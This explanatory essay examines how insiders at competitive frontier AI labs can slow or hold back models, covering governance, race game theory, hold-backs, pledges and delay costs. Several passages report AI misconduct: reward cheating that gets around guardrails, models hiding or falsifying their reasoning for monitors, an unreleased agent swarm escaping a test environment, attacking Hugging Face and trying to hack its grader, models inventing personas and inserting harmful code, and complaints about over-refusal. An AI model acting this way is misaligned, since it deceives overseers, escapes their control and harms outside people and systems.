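# What worried insiders can do inside a competitive frontier AI lab

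## Who has power inside a lab, and how competition limits it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. Many of the people who founded, run or staff these companies believe that the systems they build could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing named "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the possible effects of advanced AI (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Associated Press).

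What a worried insider can do depends on rank. A chief executive can delay a model, and directors can dismiss the chief executive. An engineer can work on safety, organise colleagues, resign or go to a regulator. How much any of this achieves depends on the powers of the job and on what rival companies do in the meantime.

### The fear inside the labs in late 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than anything on public sale, which researchers had found difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

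Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, and sometimes they cheat by getting around a safety guardrail. The newest models also show less of their reasoning. Researchers used to make models write out their steps so that a monitor could catch rule-breaking as it happened. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or write a false account of it for the monitor.

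Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable. Some would keep future frontier models inside the company that built them (internal deployment) and let outsiders benefit through narrower products for business or science. Others say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the internal-only option ("Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe") and said that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited delays in the first stage of training a recent model, which gave the company time to improve security. A recent case supports the objection to internal-only use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a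 platform where developers share AI software. As Mills noted, unreleased models were responsible.

Two dozen anonymous sources, some of them outside the companies, can't show how widespread the concern is, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or half. Statements on the record are consistent with their accounts, though. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, citing an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly endorsed a proposal by his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for industry-wide limits. Several employees also told Mills about a narrower worry, that executives will choose profits over safety when the two conflict. How justified that worry is depends partly on who makes those decisions.

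### Who can decide what

In a typical company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Ordinary shareholders have less say at all three labs.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Buyers of its shares got little control over the company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Employees receive a class of share that lets them vote only on limited matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common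 stock, only one of which the public can buy.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells the models, and can replace any director at any time. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, but these shareholders appoint no directors.

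Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 53% of Alphabet's votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026. Google DeepMind has also had no chief executive of its own since August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that co-founder Hassabis became chairman and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

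Investors with weak votes can still put pressure on a director who wants to go slowly, because they can sell their shares. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news about Hassabis. Executives and employees who own stock lose money when the price falls. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in the same month to co-found a research company, and said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that do not serve the company's purest financial interests.

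A company's legal form can give its directors some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director who gives up revenue for safety therefore has a legal answer to a shareholder who complains. Some investors may dislike that, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that they might pay less for the stock as a result. But the legal form does not require a reluctant director to exercise restraint. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable to the public.

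OpenAI's directors work under a tighter rule. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the 2025 restructuring on conditions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes the central one, that on safety and security issues directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee with authority to halt a release, which is a strong power on paper, but almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the Group. The exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation has announced. Both attend the Group's board meetings without a vote. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of the restructuring, adds that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public evidence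 of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

Directors learn about a model mostly from the managers who want to release it. This leaves the chief executive with the most day-to-day control over which models to train, how much computing power safety research gets, and when products ship. Chief executives also tend to sit on the boards that supervise them. Altman sits on both OpenAI boards. Dario Amodei sits on Anthropic's board, which is chaired by his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

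Safety staff test models and advise on whether to release them. Their authority usually comes from a safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Google's sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without added protections. OpenAI's has an internal Safety Advisory Group judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. But the company writes the framework and can change it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a more senior AGI Futures Council, made up of executives and Alphabet directors, that only makes recommendations.

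Other employees have almost no formal say, but they have skills that every lab wants and can take them elsewhere. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. The ability to leave gives senior researchers some leverage over a chief executive they consider careless. It can also discourage caution, because a lab that holds back may lose ambitious researchers to one that does not.

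### Why a worried lab may race anyway

Even if the chief executive, board and staff of one lab all agree to wait, their rivals have not agreed to do the same. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this point in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They called for an international framework to slow development and acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single lab from slowing on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

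An invented example makes the logic exact. Two equally strong labs must each choose to race or to hold back. Humanity survives with probability 80% if both race, 82% if one of them does and 95% if neither does. Provided that humanity survives, a lab values leading at 80 and trailing at 20. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. If the labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading and so expects 50. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the lab's position gives what each choice is worth to it:

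| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab races** | 0.80 × 50 = 40 | 0.82 × 80 = 65.6 |
| **The lab holds back** | 0.82 × 20 = 16.4 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |

If its rival races, a lab gets 40 by racing and 16.4 by holding back. If its rival holds back, the lab gets 65.6 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. Racing is the better choice either way, so both labs race and each gets 40, although each would get 47.5 if both held back.

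Both labs in the example know that a joint race carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. With the other numbers unchanged, a lab facing a racing rival would do better by holding back alone only if the chance of surviving a joint race fell below about 33%. So a chief executive can be sincere in public about the risk of disaster and still race. The calculation would change if second place were worth nearly as much as an even contest, or if each lab could make its restraint depend on the other's.

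*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of this problem. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

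In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than having a rival succeed is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If that figure is more than 1, they keep full safety.

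With *μ* = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team takes half precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams at full enmity, it rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is one half, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With two teams at full enmity, letting each team know its own capability, or everyone's, raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds. The paper describes this effect of information as surprising, and it is uncomfortable for an industry in which labs publish test scores and hire each other's staff.

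The model is very simple, with a single finish line and only the winner's precautions mattering, whereas in July 2026 an unreleased AI model did damage before anyone had won. It also leaves out most of the pressures on a real company. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and US labs and officials fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it would still owe if it delayed a model. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it does not get AI to build better AI. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will submit to outside evaluators even if rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei attached no such condition at the listing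 ceremony, where he said "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe.

### If the lab cares only about survival

The example assumed that each lab wants to win. Suppose instead that a lab wants only to raise the chance that humanity survives, no matter who leads. If its rival races, holding back gives an 82% chance of survival and racing gives 80%. If its rival holds back, holding back gives 95% and racing gives 82%. This lab should therefore hold back whatever its rival does. In the simplest case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams with no enmity also take full precautions.

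Yet Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and it is now racing near the front. They justify this with a premise missing from the example, which is that it matters which lab leads. If a careful lab reduces the danger more by leading than it adds by taking part, then a lab that cares only about survival should race after all.

How much safer the careful lab would have to be depends on the rival. If the rival will race regardless, the careful lab's entry lowers the chance of survival by two points, from 82% to 80%, and its leadership has to raise that chance by more than two points to make up for it. If the rival would have held back, the drop is thirteen points. If the careful lab's entry causes the rival to race, the drop is fifteen, from 95% to 80%. The premise is therefore easiest to accept for someone who is sure the others will race regardless, and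 every lab that races gives the others more reason to be sure.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) makes the defenders' practical case that a company aiming to lead on safety must also lead technically, and therefore needs a legal form that binds it to safety while still earning profits for investors. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei says there is a "gigantic difference" between AI developed with little attention to safety and AI developed by people obsessed with it. A lead can also give a company more time. Amodei told CNBC that AI now lets his company drive at 200 miles an hour where it used to drive at 60, and that pacing means choosing 90 and using the surplus to build the model properly. The 2013 model partly supports this. When all teams can see each other's capabilities,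 the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, but none when the second team catches up. However, all teams in the model follow the same rule, so it doesn't include a leader that is more careful by character, which Anthropic's argument depends on.

Critics doubt that a careful lab will stay careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. Even in Amodei's comparison, the paced speed is 1.5 times the old one. Huamani reported that other critics question a company that dwells on catastrophe while presenting itself as the logical solution. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter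 split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

The premise also suits the financial interests of the people who hold it. Dario Amodei's net worth rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion on the first day of trading. The co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, though nothing compels them to. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong or insincere. But on most days, a lab racing to make the world safer will do much the same things as one racing for money, such as raising capital, hiring well and training larger models. An outsider can tell them apart only when safety conflicts with staying ahead and the company has to give something up.

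### How to tell whether an insider changed anything

Insiders and companies both have reasons to overstate their influence, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each case. What did the company do differently? A published essay or a new committee doesn't count until a model, budget or date changes. Did the company lose revenue, time or ground to rivals by making the change? Did the change last, or did the company quietly reverse it once people stopped paying attention? Could something else explain the change, such as a technical fault, a chip shortage, a government order or bad publicity?

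OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack illustrates these questions. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that it forced the company to pause model training. The company therefore did change course, and it lost time in a close race. The pause was short, as OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but the company had also promised new safeguards and a revised safety framework, which could last longer. It is harder to say whether worried insiders made a difference. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company realized that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public and reported it to law enforcement. At that point, even a lab with no worried insiders might well have paused.

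## Holding back a model while rivals continue

A hold-back is a decision to delay, restrict or cancel the training or release of a model. A chief executive can order one at several stages without any rival's agreement. The company can delay training, or train the model and not release it. It can sell the model only to selected users, or to everyone with safeguards that block dangerous requests. It can also refuse to sell to a particular customer.

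| Choice | Danger it removes | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Anything the new model could do, until training starts | Existing models stay in use, and rivals train their own |
| Keep the model internal | Misuse by customers | Theft, accidents in testing and daily use, and faster development of an even stronger model |
| Release to selected users | Misuse by the general public | Misuse or leaks by a selected user, and every internal danger |
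| Release with safeguards | The dangerous requests that the safeguards catch | The requests they miss, and every internal danger |
| Refuse a customer | The lab's own part in what that customer does | A rival can serve the customer instead |

How much a lab can achieve alone depends on whose model would do the damage. If three labs each run an independent 5% risk of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 14%. If one lab stops, the chance falls to about 10%, provided the other two don't speed up in response. Misuse is different, because a criminal who can't get a hacking model from one lab can try another. Holding back then helps only until a rival sells something equally capable, though defenders can use that time to fix their systems.

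### Models that stay inside the company

The models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased, so keeping them off the market did not prevent it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a swarm of agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The forecast comes from a competitor who was arguing for a slowdown, though he also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

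Other tests support him on that point. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. For example, the models tried to invent online personas and slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 19 actions.

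A company can use a model heavily without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, its best model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, and it did not present holding back Model 2 as a safety measure. Customers couldn't misuse Model 2, but any hidden flaw in it could affect the code and data that staff produced with it. Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models' capabilities. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes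 situations from "very low" to "low".

A worried leader can restrict internal use too, although this is rarer. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Anthropic also promised to experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. The wait is aimed at the danger that most worries Amodei, that each model will speed up work on the next until people can't keep up. But Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait for a significantly more powerful model, perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

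### Selected users first: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

The value of such a head start depends on how far ahead the model is. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Rivals may have closed the gap sooner than the trend implied. By late June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had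 caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. If Mythos was among the models they compared, defenders had a head start of less than three months.

Anthropic itself ended the wait after about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Safeguards of this kind can block legitimate work, and customers complained about how often Anthropic's models refused. The company released updated versions of Fable and Mythos in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. These reductions could come from more accurate filters or from looser ones, and customers would notice the same improvement either way.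 To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests still got past the safeguards.

### When the government does the holding back

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Mythos 5 returned first, on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Both models were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) gives the dates.

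Anthropic had already decided to sell, so these 19 days are not evidence of what a worried insider can achieve. OpenAI's case that month is less clear-cut. The White House asked it to delay a broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release the model in stages. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so the staged release is weak evidence of restraint by OpenAI's leaders.

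State pressure has an advantage over one company holding back alone because it can slow several companies at once. In June it constrained both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither could simply take the other's customers. It did not reach Chinese developers. Axios found that use of their openly available models had surged in recent weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. But the article links the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs, so the restrictions may have had little to do with it.

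### OpenAI slows Astra

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and slowing its release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety.

OpenAI said it held Astra back because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Altman also said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The breach at Hugging Face was part of the background, but Astra had no role in it.

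Anthropic did not follow. In a 186-page report published on the Friday before OpenAI's announcement, it had argued that the safeguards it described made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It kept using Model 2 internally, and it released its commercially friendlier versions of Fable and Mythos at about the time OpenAI said that Astra was nearly ready. An analyst quoted by Axios thought that a leading lab that declined to pause while others did would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. This is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma predicts when one lab slows down and the other does not.

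OpenAI ended the hold-back in September, although by then it had concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold, a more serious finding than it had made in August. It released the model broadly but at first limited the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, and it warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. The delay changed when and how OpenAI released the model.

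The hold-back lasted at most about six weeks, the time between the announcement and the end of September. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, still considered it a good sign. In her view, pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the August hold-back was not a one-off.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused. If he is right, staff discontent was one cause of the August decision, alongside the Hugging Face breach. The company was also going through a federal review whose details aren't public.

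### Anthropic delays training

Three months after declining to pause, Anthropic announced a delay to an earlier stage of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, disclosed that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, so until it starts there is no new model to steal, misuse or lose control of. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

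Anthropic is using the delay to work on the alignment of its model and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build the models, had already moved to safety and security work in recent months, and the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims to have found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company has also begun to check how major new training methods affect alignment before using them. These measures matter because a delay would only postpone the danger if everyone kept working on capabilities.

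Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

Amodei's remark about driving at 90 miles an hour when 200 is possible gives a scale for measuring Anthropic's slowdown. At 90, work takes about 2.2 times as long, so a new generation of models that took 26 weeks at full speed (an invented figure) would take about 58. A six-week delay lengthens the cycle to 32 weeks, an average of about 163 miles an hour. Adding the 14-day wait, with no overlap, lowers the average to 153. Moving more than 100 people off the model-building teams will slow things further, by an amount outsiders can't calculate. Unless that effect is very large, or the January date slips to spring, Anthropic's pace will still be well above 90.

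Amodei defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, though it is small compared with the speed-up that AI has brought to research.

Outsiders also have trouble verifying a decision to hold back a model. Nobody can observe the training run that would have started in November, and a company could describe an ordinary technical delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), access similar to an employee's, so they are better placed to check. Besides conscience, the company faced public pressure. Days before its stock market listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe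 lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

OpenAI responded on the day of the announcement with an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it may exceed human intelligence. Because these limits would be shared, OpenAI gives up little until others accept them. By early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would delay its training in response.

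Amodei expects restraint to spread less directly, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Some evidence supports this. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI would match the commitment. However, accepting outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than losing weeks of training, and in August Anthropic didn't copy OpenAI's more demanding step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but says it doesn't always do so. He also objects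 that a company running both races draws its rivals into both, and that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate.

### Refusing a customer: the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 showed how quickly a rival can step in. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

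If Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms to keep frontier AI out of certain military uses, OpenAI's agreement almost entirely defeated that aim. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics note that its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI almost certainly took more than an afternoon to negotiate the deal, so it might have signed even if Anthropic had accepted the terms. In that case, Anthropic's refusal didn't cause the deal, but it still did little to prevent those military uses.

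The refusal still kept Anthropic's own models out of uses the company objected to, at a real cost, and showed that a lab could turn down a powerful customer and survive. In the days that followed, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Consumers therefore replaced some of the lost business, though the downloads may be worth less than a government contract.

The case for acting alone is weakest when a lab turns away a customer, because the customer is likely to go to a competitor. It is stronger for accidents inside a lab. If Anthropic postpones a training run, it also postpones any accident that model might have had, whatever its rivals do. The risk from rivals' models remains, and may grow if they speed up to take advantage of the delay.

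Rivals also affect how long a lab is willing to wait. In the week before the Axios article, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, which now applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. When competition is fiercest, a lab with such a policy loses its stated reason to hold back if it has fallen behind.

### What a delay costs

Altman acknowledged in September that a shift of focus to safety would have a cost, and said it would be worth it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the size. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). A quarter has 13 weeks, so this is about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that a new model arrives eight weeks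 late and that the company loses a tenth of its revenue during those weeks:

$1.3 billion × 8 × 0.10 ≈ $1 billion

Under the same assumptions, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. If its expenses had stayed the same, losing $1 billion in revenue would have nearly tripled that loss.

The one-tenth figure is a guess. It is low because most revenue continues during a delay. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the November decision doesn't affect the models already on sale. The calculation also assumes that revenue would otherwise have stayed flat and that customers who leave come back as soon as the new model appears.

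The estimated cost is much higher if revenue is growing rather than flat. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter. If all of this growth depended on new models, an eight-week delay would put the company's revenue eight weeks behind, making it about 21% lower at any moment than without the delay. In a quarter that should have brought in $25 billion, the company would lose about $5.3 billion, and similar losses would follow for as long as the growth continued. This is close to a worst case, since some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models, but the true cost could still be well above $1 billion.

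Dean Ball, a policy writer who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, wrote that a lab earns back a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote in the same passage, which Willison (2026) quoted in June. If rivals keep to their schedule, an eight-week delay removes 31% of a 26-week window, or 62% of a 13-week one.

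The stage at which a lab stops matters financially as well as for safety. A lab that postpones a release has already paid for the training and has less time to earn the money back. A lab that postpones training also postpones part of the expense, although it may still owe money for the chips it has reserved. Anthropic postponed training in November, and its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That weakens the common excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a hold-back, but one day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

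Ball was writing about delays the government had caused, which affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument about the window applies most strongly when one lab waits and the others don't. If all the leading labs start eight weeks later, each still has about as long as before to earn its money back.

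## Getting rivals bound by the same limits

A delay hurts a lab less when its rivals accept the same one. A worried leader can seek this through an agreement among the labs or a law that covers them all. An agreement can come sooner, but any lab that dislikes the terms can refuse to join. A law also binds unwilling labs, if they operate where it applies and the legislature acts in time.

### A pledge that waits for others

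A conditional commitment is a promise to act that takes effect only if named others do the same. It lets a chief executive sign early without the risk of slowing down alone.

Imagine five equally strong labs and a pledge to delay their next training runs by three months, which takes effect once four have signed. Suppose that each lab that slows down makes the world safer by an amount worth 3 points to every one of the five, and that slowing down costs the lab itself 5 points. A lab that slows down alone ends up at −2, so none does. The pledge changes the sums:

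| Other labs that sign | Result for a lab that signs | Result for a lab that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 7 | 0 |
| Four | 10 | 12 |

Suppose five labs are considering a pledge to slow down that takes effect once four of them sign. A lab that expects exactly three others to sign should sign too, because its signature makes the other three slow down as well. Once four have signed, the fifth does better by staying out, since it benefits from their restraint without slowing down itself. Every lab would therefore like to be the one that stays out, and if they all wait for the others to sign, the pledge never takes effect. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but lets any one lab block the pledge.

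The lab that stays out can also leave the signers worse off. Suppose it uses the three months to take the lead, and each signer loses 8 points as a result. The four signers then end up at −1, instead of the 0 they would have had without a pledge. A pledge should therefore specify which labs must join, starting with the front-runner, and not just how many.

Suppose all four signers agree to slow down, but one keeps training in secret. The cheat gets 9 points instead of 7, and the honest three get 4 each. If discovery ends the deal and returns everyone to 0, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below 22%. If secret training also wins a lead worth another 20 points, honesty is the better choice only when inspectors catch cheating more than about 76% of the time.

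### What a deal has to settle

The labs first have to define what they are limiting, because a lab can shift computing power from a restricted model to its other models. In August 2026, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI moved the model into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2% and offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the combined allocation beforehand, and that the combined allocation fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was trying to contain one model, not evade a limit, but a lab that had agreed to limit only its most capable model could do the same and keep using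 nearly all of its computing power.

Limits on time have gaps too. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers models that advance the frontier and research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but the company decides which models and research qualify. Even an honest lab could find this hard to decide. Pachocki (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has usually come intertwined with general progress in AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to training the early AI assistants.

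The length of the wait also matters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days grossly inadequate. If six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) takes off, as he supposes, the waits add up to 84 days. Amodei's aim in September was an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require would add about 12 to 18 months over six generations, which is within that range. Still, a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up, since 14 days lengthen a 26-week cycle by 8% but a four-week cycle by 50%. Amodei has also said that the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

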